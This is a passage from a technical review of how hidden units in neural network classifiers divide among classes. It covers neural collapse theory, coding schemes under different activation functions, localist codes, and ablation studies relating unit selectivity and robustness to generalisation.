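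They also replaced the final layer of two deep image classifiers, ResNet18 and ResNet50, with a small ReLU classifier with 1,000 hidden units, and trained the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to the theorem, images of a class differ only in the strength of their pattern, so they expected that rescaling this classifier's inputs to a common size would strengthen the collapse, and it did.

### Where the conditions fail

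The data used by Elfwing and colleagues do not meet the theorem's condition. They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1 without subtracting an average image, so no two images can have a negative inner product. Their network's hidden units do have biases, which can have the same effect as the subtraction because $w \cdot (x - \bar x)$ equals $w \cdot x$ minus a constant. A network with biases can therefore compute the same function from the original images, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it.

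Subtracting the average would probably not be enough for all ten digits. A four and a nine often share most of their ink, so many such pairs would still have positive inner products. For more than two classes, the proof also limits how much the images within a class can differ. With ten classes, its condition fails if any two images of the same digit have a cosine similarity below about 0.73, and such pairs must be common in handwriting.

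A more serious limitation is that, for more than two classes, Min and colleagues assume that every hidden unit already favours one class before training. With ten classes, each unit's initial output weights must have a cosine of at least 0.94 with the final 9-to-1 pattern. Random weights would almost never satisfy this, so the proof assumes much of the division it is supposed to explain. It does show that training completes and preserves the division, and the experiment with three digits is encouraging because it began with ordinary random weights. Min and colleagues consider this assumption about the starting weights a limitation. The two-class proof needs only a mild condition that random weights usually meet.

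The softmax network also has SiLU units, whose activations can fall to −0.28, so positive and negative terms in the inner product of two class means can cancel. For example, a hidden unit with an activation of 10 on both threes and eights adds 100 to the inner product, and about 72 other units with an activation of 5 on threes and −0.28 on eights would cancel this. A network with 2,000 SiLU units could therefore have orthogonal class means and still contain several strongly shared units. But the negative activations are too small to allow extensive sharing among units with high activations.

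SiLU networks may not collapse fully. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured the spread of activations within classes relative to the spread between them. This ratio fell below 0.01 in ReLU networks with five hidden layers. SiLU networks did not clearly reach even a looser threshold of 0.05 in 1,000 epochs of training with squared error. When Rupa used only cross-entropy, the ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, although the network had labelled every training image correctly since epoch 10.

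Elfwing and colleagues trained for just 50 epochs, so their softmax network was probably far from full collapse. The theorem may still help explain the division of units, because in it the classes separate early in training, long before the activations within each class line up.

Results for one hidden layer may not carry over to deep networks either. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) analysed models with several layers of weights after the free activations. In these models, with cross-entropy and a weight penalty, collapse is generally not the best solution, because the penalty favours arrangements with fewer dimensions. They argue that collapse is still common in practice because the training landscape contains more collapsed solutions than solutions of other kinds.

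### Squared error can separate classes too

The theory does not support the conclusion that cross-entropy divides hidden units among classes while squared error shares them, even though the large-target network used squared error and had units on all ten lists.

*The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) studied squared error with the usual targets of 1 and 0 and free activations that could be negative. Over a balanced dataset of $C$ classes, the targets for each class average $1/C$. Without a penalty on the output biases, the biases supply this average and the class means form a simplex. With a strong penalty, the biases shrink and the activations have to supply the average instead.

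Building on an earlier theorem, Massion and colleagues showed that this moves the class means smoothly from a simplex to an orthogonal frame, a set of equally long vectors at right angles. The inner products of the class means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are

$$\mu_i \cdot \mu_j \;\propto\; \delta_{ij} - \frac{\beta}{C},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\beta$ is 1 as long as the bias penalty is below a threshold, which depends on the other penalties. Above it, $\beta$ is the threshold divided by the penalty. With ten classes, the cosine between two class means is −0.11 up to the threshold, −0.05 at twice the threshold, and close to 0 for a very strong penalty. The shape itself never changes, because subtracting the average from an orthogonal frame always gives a simplex.

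If activations can be negative, orthogonal class means can be rotated so that classes share hidden units. ReLU prevents this because its outputs are never negative. In *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, Tirer and Bruna (2022) added a ReLU layer to a squared-error model without biases. They proved that the optimal class means are non-negative and orthogonal, under a technical condition that held in all their numerical experiments. Two non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no unit is positive in both, so each class must use a separate set of units.

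In this idealised model, squared error produces an even cleaner block-diagonal pattern than cross-entropy. The output weights are proportional to the class means, so each unit has a positive weight to its own class and zero weight to every other class. All the absolute weight would therefore lie inside the diagonal blocks, compared with half under cross-entropy.

Trained networks divide their units among classes much less cleanly. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained ReLU networks with squared error for 300 epochs. For each class, they counted the units in the last of six hidden layers that output zero on every training image of that class. If no two classes shared a unit, at least 90 per cent of units would output zero for an average class in a ten-class dataset, and at least 99 per cent in a 100-class dataset.

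| Dataset | Silent units per class, before training | Late in training | If units were disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19% | 26% | at least 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 21% | 29% | at least 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 24% | at least 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 56% | at least 99% |

On average, a unit in the MNIST networks was active on at least one image from 7.4 of the ten digits. A single image out of thousands is enough to count a unit as active for a class, so many units may respond to most of those digits only rarely. Still, the standard measures of neural collapse had fallen sharply in these networks, so a network can come close to the predicted geometry while most of its units remain active for several classes.

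The timing also differs from the theorem of Min and colleagues, in which units separate early. On CIFAR-10, the share of silent units fell from 14 to 3 per cent partway through training and rose to 24 per cent only at the end. If the units were dividing among the classes, they did so late. This does not contradict the theorem, because these networks were deeper and used a different error measure, but it suggests that units can also separate later in training.

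Training with squared error made more units silent for particular classes, so squared error alone does not make classes share units. Something else, such as the target of 2,000 or the SiLU units, must explain the units on all ten lists in the large-target network.

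## How do activation functions, targets and data change the division?

Cross-entropy and squared error can both lead to class-specific units, so the division must also depend on other choices, such as the activation function. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) used statistical physics to work out how hidden units divide up the classes in very wide networks. They found a different arrangement for each of three activation functions.

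### Wide networks that have to learn features

Their networks are fully connected, with $N$ units in each hidden layer and no output biases. The output for class $j$ is

$$y_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} v_{kj}\,a_k,$$

and the theory applies when $N$ and the number of training images are both large. Dividing by $N$ forces the hidden units to learn. If the activations are unrelated to the output weights, positive and negative products mostly cancel, their sum grows only like $\sqrt{N}$, and the output is close to zero. To reach a target of 1, the activations have to line up with the output weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ instead would let the network fit its training images with hidden units that are still almost random, which researchers call lazy learning.

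The theory does not follow a single training run. It describes networks drawn at random, where a set of weights $\theta$ has probability

$$P(\theta) \propto P_0(\theta)\, e^{-E(\theta)/\tau}.$$

Here $E$ is the squared error on the training images, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $P_0$ is a bell-shaped distribution that favours small weights. When $\tau$ is very low, nearly every network drawn this way fits the training images, and those with small weights are the most likely. The distribution the networks are drawn from is called a Bayesian posterior, and very long training with weight decay and a little random noise would sample from it too. The researchers also strengthened the preference for small output weights for larger training sets, because otherwise the output weights would grow and undo the division by $N$.

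They describe each hidden unit by its code, the subset of classes that activate it. With three classes, a unit with the code 1-0-0 responds only to the first class, and one with the code 1-1-0 responds to the first two. Their simplest task has three classes and inputs at right angles to each other. The labels are random, with half the inputs in the first class and a quarter in each of the others. Since no input resembles any other, any class structure in the hidden units comes from the labels.

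### Three coding schemes

In linear networks, where the activation is the total $z_k$, every unit responds to every class with a different strength. The output weights follow a bell curve, and no group of units is distinct from the rest. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this analog coding.

Sigmoid networks use redundant coding, in which the units fall into a few large groups and all units in a group have the same code and nearly the same output weights. For example, a unit with the code 1-1-0 has positive weights to the first two classes and a negative weight to the third.

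ReLU networks use sparse coding. In a network with 500 hidden units, three units had very large activations and output weights, and each responded to one class. The other 497 had nearly identical output weights, and their responses depended little on class. The three units' activations and output weights both grow like $\sqrt{N}$, so their product grows like $N$ and cancels the division by $N$. A sigmoid's activation cannot exceed 1, so no single sigmoid unit could cancel the division in this way.

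Top-ten lists would be misleading for the sparse network because each class's list would contain one unit that matters and nine that do not distinguish the classes. The overlap between lists would mostly reflect those nine.

When van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2025) published the work in *Nature Communications*, they reported the same three schemes.

### One unit or half the layer?

Researchers often summarise a layer with a similarity matrix, or kernel, which has one entry for each pair of inputs:

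$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k a_k(x)\,a_k(x').$$

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky use a two-class example to show that networks with different divisions of hidden units can have the same matrix of similarities between inputs. In one network, each class activates only one unit, which is different for each class. In the other, each class activates a different half of the units. Suppose that both networks have 500 units and that active units have an activation of $A$ in the first network and 1 in the second. Two inputs from the same class then have a similarity of $A^2/500$ in the first network and $250/500 = 0.5$ in the second. Two inputs from different classes have a similarity of 0 in both. The matrices are identical if $A = \sqrt{250} \approx 15.8$.

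However, the networks would respond very differently to damage. Removing one class-specific unit from the first network would destroy its ability to respond to that class, while removing one of the 250 units in the second would lower the class's output by less than half a per cent. Measures of neural collapse also can't distinguish the two networks, so one has to look at individual units.

### Why saturation matters

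Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, found a mechanism that helps explain the difference between sigmoids and ReLUs. They trained networks with one hidden layer of either ReLU or tanh units on four clusters of inputs, two in each of two classes. Tanh is an S-shaped function like the sigmoid, but it runs from −1 to 1. The tanh units mostly learned the difference between the two classes, while many ReLU units came to favour one cluster within a class.

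Each step of training changes a unit's incoming weights $w$ by

$$\Delta w \propto \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(w \cdot x_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error passed back for input $x_i$ and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for inputs that activate it and 0 for the rest, so a small initial preference for one cluster grows, as in the theorem of Min and colleagues. A tanh unit that responds strongly to one cluster is on the flat part of its curve there, so that cluster contributes little to the next step and the other cluster in the class can catch up.

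The researchers capped the ReLU's activation at 1 to check that the flat top was responsible. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect.

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes how most units can end up learning little. Units that happen to start better aligned with the target learn faster and reduce the error, which weakens the training signal for the rest. Weight decay then dominates the slower units, and they stay close to where they started.

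ReLUs do not always lead to specialised units, though. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied ReLU networks that had to respond to their inputs in several contexts. They found that the networks tended to reuse hidden units across contexts, and they attribute this partly to the speed of learning. Specialisation therefore also depends on how much the parts of a task have in common.

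Like the ReLU, the SiLU flattens out only when a unit's total input is negative, so SiLU networks should tend towards specialised units. The softmax network of Elfwing and colleagues fits this prediction, but their large-target network, which has the same kind of hidden units, does not.

### Raising the target for wrong classes

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also changed the targets while keeping the activation function fixed. In sigmoid networks on the three-class task, they kept the target for the correct class at 1 and raised the target for the wrong classes from 0.1 to 0.5.

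| Target for wrong classes | Codes among the hidden units |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

At 0.1, the network had units for each class alone and for each pair of classes. The single-class units disappeared first for the two smaller classes and then for the large one. At 0.5, every unit served at least two classes, and a small fraction served all three.

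A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the classes are equally common, activations are exactly 0 or 1, and the layer contains either the three single-class codes or the three two-class codes in equal shares. With a wrong-class target of 0.5, an image of the first class must produce outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With single-class codes, only the 1-0-0 units respond. They make up a third of the layer, so each needs output weights of 3, 1.5 and 1.5, whose squares add up to 13.5. With two-class codes, both the 1-1-0 and the 1-0-1 units respond, so weights of 1.5 to each of a unit's own classes and 0 to the third are enough, and the squares add up to 4.5. With a wrong-class target of 0.1, the sums are 9.2 and 5.9, so sharing reduces the sum much less. The calculation ignores the incoming weights, and it cannot explain why any single-class units remain at 0.1.

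At 0.5, the theory has solutions with only three codes, but the one with four is far more probable, so the network doesn't simply use as few codes as possible. The codes appear only when noise is low. At a temperature of 0.08, the hidden units had no class structure, and at 0.07 some of them began to show codes.

This experiment doesn't directly show how the large-target network behaves, because the targets were changed differently. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky raised the target for wrong classes relative to the correct one, while Elfwing and colleagues raised the target for the correct class and left the others at zero. The transitions also come from sigmoid networks, whereas the large-target network has SiLU hidden units.

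### Do the codes carry over to new images?

The researchers then trained networks with 100 units per hidden layer on 100 MNIST images of zeros, ones and twos. All three schemes appeared again. The ReLU network had three strongly active units, one for each digit, and these responded to the same digits in test images. The sigmoid network had large groups of units that responded to one or two digits, and these codes also appeared on test images, except for some difficult ones.

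CIFAR-10 gave a different result. A sigmoid network trained on 100 greyscale pictures from the first three classes had codes on the training images that looked just like those for MNIST, but on test images the codes disappeared and the network's outputs were almost random. With all ten classes, all 50,000 training images and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the codes carried over to test images to varying degrees, and the network classified 45 per cent of those images correctly.

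A unit can be strongly class-specific on the training images because the network has memorised their labels. Elfwing and colleagues built their top-ten lists from training images. Their softmax network did almost as well on test images, so its lists would probably look similar if they were built from those, and this would be easy to check.

Learning features didn't help these networks much on new images. They had lower test error than networks with random features, but mainly because their predictions varied less from one sampled network to another. Their average predictions were not much better.

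Van Meegen and Sompolinsky ask why nobody had reported such clear coding schemes before. Their networks differ from ordinary ones in the added noise and in the penalty on output weights, which grows with the size of the training set. Since sparse and redundant codes also appeared in training without noise, they conclude that the penalty seems crucial, and they know of no common training procedure that uses a similar one. In ReLU networks, however, every run without noise ended with a less sparse arrangement than the theory predicts, probably because training got stuck in a local minimum.

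This limits how far the theory applies to the digit networks of Elfwing and colleagues, who mention no weight penalty for them. Even a ReLU version might not have one dominant unit per digit after training.

### What the data contribute

For *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), Gale, Martin and Bowers built artificial data to control how much the members of a class had in common. Each input was a string of 500 zeros and ones, divided into ten blocks of 50. In each input, the block assigned to its class was all ones. The other nine blocks were random, and in the standard data a third of their entries were ones.

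The standard network had one hidden layer of sigmoid units and 50 outputs. It was trained on 500 inputs, 50 per class, and each class had its own target pattern with 25 outputs on. All networks reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers counted a hidden unit as a local code if its activations on one class were all higher, or all lower, than its activations on every other input by more than 0.05. This is the strict localist test with a minimum gap, but it also counts units that identify a class by being inactive.

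Local codes usually made up 0 to 10 per cent of the hidden layer. Their number was highest in layers of about 1,000 units, and their share in layers of about 500. The number fell in larger layers, and the researchers suggest that a network with so much spare capacity does not need local codes.

Fewer training examples per class led to more local codes, as did sparser inputs, especially when only a ninth of the random entries were ones. At that level, any two members of the same class were more alike than any two members of different classes. A unit can then identify a class on its own simply by detecting the block that its members share.

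Damaging the block had the opposite effect. When the researchers randomly turned a fraction $P$ of its ones into zeros in each input, the number of local codes in a layer of 500 units was approximately

$$20.6 - 30.7\sqrt{P}.$$

Turning off a tenth of the block cut the number of local codes from about 21 to 11. Turning off around 40 per cent eliminated them, even though ones were still nearly twice as dense in the block as in the rest of the input. Handwritten digits rarely have any pixels that are the same in every example, so we should expect few units in an MNIST network to pass such a strict test.

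Switching to one output per class left very few local codes in the hidden layer. The researchers had worried that this would encourage local codes, which is why they had first used patterns of 25 active outputs. Gale and colleagues suggest that having some local codes helps a network, but that learning them helps less when the outputs already provide them. They therefore expect local codes to be more likely in the middle layers of deep classifiers than in the last hidden layer.

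This result seems to conflict with the theory of cross-entropy training, which predicts a separate set of units for each class in the last hidden layer of a classifier with one output per class. The activation function explains part of the conflict. Gale and colleagues used sigmoid units for this comparison, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky also found sigmoid units that served two classes. A single unusual input can also make a unit fail the strict test, even if the unit usually responds to one class. Still, given this result, it is unsafe to assume that one output per class leads to one set of hidden units per class.

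Dropout randomly switches off a share of the hidden units at each training step. Gale and colleagues trained between 220 and 310 networks at each of five dropout rates.

| Dropout rate | Mean number of local codes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

They argue that local codes protect against this kind of noise. With 20 per cent dropout, a class represented by many units loses about a fifth of its information at every step, while a class with one dedicated unit loses nothing four fifths of the time. Duplicate units can preserve the information when that unit is dropped. The average of 74 local codes for ten classes at the highest dropout rate suggests many duplicates.

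However, the number of local codes fell slightly at a dropout rate of 20 per cent. This drop is about six times its standard error, so sampling error doesn't explain it, and neither does the argument about noise. Dropout made little difference either way at the rates people normally use, 20 to 50 per cent.

### Why might the large-target network share units?

The two digit networks were trained on the same images, and both had 2,000 hidden units and one output per class, so none of the factors that Gale and colleagues varied can explain the contrast between them. At least four other explanations are possible, but Elfwing and colleagues tested none of them.

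The size of the target is the most obvious factor that could change the division. If the target is $T$ and all hidden and output units are ReLUs, dividing the network's weights and hidden biases by $\sqrt{T}$ turns its training steps into those of a network with a target of 1. A target of 2,000 therefore has nearly the same effect as a target of 1 with initial weights $\sqrt{2{,}000} \approx 45$ times smaller. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews a similar result for simple linear networks, in which the shape of the learning curve depends on the target divided by the product of the initial weights.

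But small initial weights should make units more class-specific. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) presents a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random initial weights. As the initial weights are made smaller, each unit turns towards a single cluster of inputs early in training. If a large target acted only like smaller initial weights, the large-target network would share fewer units than a network with a target of 1.

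The output biases are an exception to this scaling. Relative to the target, they learn 2,000 times more slowly than they would with a target of 1. If all ten scores need to move up or down together, hidden units that are active on every digit may have to produce most of that shift. The sigmoid networks of van Meegen and Sompolinsky had no output biases, and they developed 1-1-1 units when the targets for all classes were well above zero. The always-active units in the large-target network may similarly shift all the scores, but downward, since its scores are far below zero on average.

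Another possible explanation is the SiLU at the outputs, because it lets very negative wrong scores add almost nothing to the error. With linear outputs, a wrong score of −1,200 would add $1{,}200^2/2{,}000 = 720$ to the error, more than a third of the error from giving the correct class an output of zero. With SiLU outputs, a unit that lowers all ten scores on every image does no harm as long as other units raise the correct score again. The network with a target of 1 also had SiLU outputs, but its highest wrong scores were mostly close to zero, where the SiLU is not yet flat. This explanation may therefore require both SiLU outputs and the large target.

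The negative range of the SiLU hidden units seems a less promising explanation. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for a class receives no gradient from it, while a SiLU unit usually still receives a small one and could gradually start responding to that class again. However, an activation of −0.28 is tiny in a network whose scores are in the thousands. The softmax network also has the same hidden units, so if the negative range matters, we would expect it to cause more sharing there.

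Finally, the difference might come from the initial weights. Elfwing and colleagues do not say how they initialised the digit networks or whether both started from the same weights. Wang showed that the relative size of a unit's incoming and output weights can determine whether one unit learns a feature or several share it. In their deeper networks, Elfwing and colleagues drew the initial output weights with a standard deviation of 0.00001 and the previous layer's weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they did something similar here, units that began active on every digit also began with nearly equal weights to every output, and some of them may have stayed shared.

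An experiment that changes one feature of the large-target network at a time could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Slow output biases | Multiply the learning rate of the output biases by 2,000 | Fewer units on many lists |
| Outputs that ignore very negative scores | Use linear outputs | Fewer units on many lists |
| Negative range of the hidden units | Use ReLU hidden units | Fewer units on many lists |
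| Initial weights | Change the scale of the initial weights and the random seed | Sharing changes with the starting weights |

Some explanations may only work together, so it would be best to train every combination, with targets of both 1 and 2,000. Two settings for each of these five features give 32 kinds of network. Ten random seeds for each would bring the total to 320, which is practical because the networks are small. Softmax networks that start from the same weights, and top-ten lists from before training, would serve as comparisons.

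## Do networks that generalise better have fewer class-specific units?

A network generalises well if it is accurate on images it did not see in training. Among the digit networks of Elfwing and colleagues, those with more sharing generalised better, but the study compared only one network of each kind. Morcos and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and concluded that those that generalise badly depend more on individual hidden units. They also concluded that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it, and suggested that highly class-specific units may even be harmful. The two conclusions come from different experiments, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

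### Removing units until the network fails

Their main method was ablation, setting a unit's activation to zero on every image and measuring what the network loses. They used three kinds of ReLU network: a fully connected one for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. To measure how much a network depends on individual units in general, they removed more and more units in random order and recorded the accuracy. The area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of units removed measures the network's robustness. Suppose a ten-class network stays at 100 per cent accuracy until 80 per cent of its units are gone, and then drops to chance. The area is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If it drops to chance after losing only 20 per cent of its units, the area is 0.28.

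They first shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could get those images right only by memorising them. Memorising should take up more of the network's units, so removing units at random should be more likely to remove one that matters. As units were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels on all three datasets, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster loss.

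On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the memorising networks also lost accuracy faster when the researchers added random noise to all units at once. So memorisation seems to make a network fragile to more than the loss of single units. Memorising networks also don't necessarily keep memorised answers and general rules in separate units. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studied arithmetic networks whose training data included wrong answers, and found that the general rule was spread across the network and mixed with the memorised answers. Removing units recovered only part of the accuracy that the rule could provide.

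Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the initial weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a smaller generalisation error. The networks fell into distinct clusters, but the relationship also appeared within clusters.

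The strongest correlation they report is 0.914, between the area and test accuracy in a separate set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. This is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The researchers then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. This pick had the highest test accuracy in 13 per cent of draws, was among the best five in 83 per cent and was among the best ten in 98 per cent. The corresponding rates for a random pick would be about 2, 10 and 21 per cent.

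Robustness to ablation can therefore predict, without any test images, how well a network generalises. This does not show that robustness causes good generalisation, because the 192 networks differed in learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step), and either could affect both robustness and generalisation.

### Depending on single units is not the same as having class-specific ones

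None of these experiments measured class selectivity. A network can depend heavily on a unit that every class shares, for example if it has only one curve detector and uses it to recognise all ten digits. If each class has 250 units of its own, the network can be entirely class-specific without depending on any one unit. The correlation of 0.914 therefore does not show whether better networks have fewer class-specific units.

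Morcos and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without batch normalization. The networks with batch normalization withstood ablation much better. Their feature maps also had lower class selectivity and higher mutual information, which suggests that each map helped to distinguish several classes. But batch normalization changes much else about training, so we can't attribute its benefits to the lower selectivity.

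Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, made a similar comparison and found no gain in accuracy. They trained AlexNet on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and measured how much removing each feature map reduced accuracy on the most affected class. With batch normalization, this reduction was smaller, but overall accuracy was about the same. With 50 per cent dropout on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead, the reduction was much smaller and overall accuracy was 2 per cent lower. A smaller reduction could mean that the network has more copies of each class-specific unit rather than more sharing between classes. With dropout, though, Network Dissection also found fewer maps that matched a single visual concept, so the units had probably become less specific.

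Larger models usually generalise better, so model size offers another comparison. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* examined vision models with up to 5 billion weights and language models with up to 30 billion, looking for units whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. These recurring units became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. The number of recurring units rose roughly as the total number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has only about four times as many recurring ones. Larger models therefore have a greater number of highly selective units, but these make up a smaller share of the total. This evidence is indirect, because selectivity here means responding to one coherent feature, which need not be a class, but it counts against a simple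 rule that better networks have less selective units.

### Does removing a class-specific unit do less damage?

Morcos and colleagues based their other conclusion mainly on removing one unit at a time and comparing each unit's class selectivity index with how much its removal raised the test loss. In the MNIST networks the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing a more selective feature map tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective maps did no more damage than removing others.

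Depth complicates these figures. In all three kinds of network, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. Selectivity rose with depth in the two convolutional networks. If we pool the layers, class-specific units can look unimportant because more of them are in later layers. The following invented network has two units in each of two layers.

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity index | Test errors added by removal |
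|---|---|---|---|
| P | First | 0.1 | 50 |
| Q | First | 0.2 | 60 |
| R | Second | 0.6 | 10 |
| S | Second | 0.7 | 20 |

Within each layer, damage is greater for the more selective unit. Across all four units, however, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues found this reversal in real networks. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random starts for each setting. They ranked units by mutual information or Kullback-Leibler selectivity, removed them progressively in that order, and compared the test error with the error after random removal. When they ranked units from both hidden layers of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least information did more damage than random removal. The difference was severe with dropout, because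 nearly all the low-scoring units were in the first layer, and the second layer can't work without the general features from the first.

When they ranked the units in each layer separately, the result mostly reversed. In ReLU networks, removing the units with the lowest scores usually did less damage than random removal, and removing those with the highest scores did more. Exceptions included the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, where removing the units with the lowest Kullback-Leibler selectivity did more damage than random removal. Results were unclear for sigmoid networks and for networks with batch normalization.

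Depth cannot explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found, because the correlation was also negative within individual early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, although the later layers showed no correlation. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a similar dependence on depth in ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. In the first three of the network's four groups of layers, removing the most class-selective feature maps first did less damage than removing maps at random. In the last group it did more, as one would expect close to the outputs.

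Ranadive and colleagues used batch normalization, which may be why the early layers of their networks behaved differently from those of Amjad and colleagues. They also found that removing class-selective maps from the early groups did the most damage in the first few epochs of training, when average selectivity in those layers was at its peak. They suggest that early class-specific units are left over from a crude first solution, in which every layer helps to pick out classes directly. A trained network may therefore contain class-specific units that were useful early in training but no longer are.

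### Losses that an average hides

Removing a class-specific unit can lower overall accuracy only by a limited amount. Suppose a ReLU unit is active on just one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Setting it to zero changes nothing on images of the other 999, so removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every image of that class. Removing a unit active on half the classes could lower it by up to 50 points. Overall accuracy is therefore biased against class-specific units as a measure of a unit's importance. The bias is much smaller on MNIST, where each class makes up about a tenth of the images.

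Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single unit can sharply lower accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed each unit of AlexNet and ResNet18 networks in turn and recorded the change in accuracy for every class. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing a feature map that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a map that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, each removal lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but more than half of them lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

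In the bed example, the two losses add up to 38 points, but averaged over 365 classes they lower overall accuracy by only 0.10 points. This explains the small overall change without the gains in other classes that later researchers sometimes cite. Some classes did gain slightly, but they had no evident connection to the unit.

Picking the worst of 365 classes for every unit would produce some large drops by chance, so the researchers needed a control. They rotated the layer's activations at random, which creates new directions that each mix many units, and removed those directions one at a time. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing real units did. Selectivity also helped to predict the worst-hit class. A simple classifier that used each unit's selectivity for every class was right for 38 per cent of units in networks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.3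 per cent for random guessing. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less but accuracy on one class more, which agrees with both Morcos and colleagues and the view that selective units have a function.

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that removing selective units can improve classification. They removed each of the 4,096 units in layers fc6 and fc7 of AlexNet and VGG-19, and compared the change in loss with the unit's selectivity index.

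| Network | Rank correlation in fc6 | Rank correlation in fc7 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

The figures each come from a single layer, so Simpson's paradox can't explain them, though the dilution of losses over 1,000 classes probably can in part.

The improvements were tiny, and they were in loss, not accuracy. Removing one selective unit from AlexNet's fc6 layer lowered the loss by 0.051 per cent, while removing the median unit in that layer raised it by 0.053 per cent. Kanda and colleagues also used only five of the 50 images in each class, the ones the network recognised best. Loss on such easy images mostly reflects how confident the network is in answers that are already right.

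In the more selective half of the units in fc6, there were 597 (29 per cent) whose removal lowered the loss. Removing a typical unit in this group raised the loss on the unit's own class and lowered it on the others. The rise suggests that even these units helped with the class they responded to. The fall is less informative because it was almost guaranteed once the researchers had chosen units whose removal lowered the total loss.

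Kanda and colleagues then removed many units together and compared layers of 1,000 units that mixed selective and non-selective units in different proportions. A mixture gave better accuracy than either kind alone. "Non-selective" is relative here, because the median index in AlexNet's two layers was about 0.9, the score a unit would get if it responded equally to about 50 of the 1,000 classes.

### Two copies of one detector

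Removing single units has another weakness, which measuring each class separately does not fix. Suppose a digit network recognises threes with unit A and an exact copy, A′. On a three, each adds 5 to the score for three, and the highest wrong score is 4. Unit B is shared by fives and eights. On a five or an eight, B adds 5 to the scores for both digits, other units add 1 to the correct one, and the highest score among the remaining digits is again 4.

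| Units removed | Score for the correct digit | Digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 5 on threes | None |
| A′ only | 5 on threes | None |
| A and A′ | 0 on threes | All threes |
| B only | 1 on fives and eights | All fives and eights |

The network recognises threes only because of A and A′, but removing either one alone has no effect because the other can replace it. By the same test, the shared unit is essential. Removing one unit measures whether the rest of the network can replace it, which is different from how much it contributes. If class-specific units have more copies than shared ones, single removals will make them look useless.

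There are reasons to expect such copies. In Min and colleagues' theorem, training turns all the units of a class into versions of one detector. Dropout also encourages copying. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and these lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true ones. The researchers argue that a memorising network has only enough copies to withstand the dropout it was trained with.

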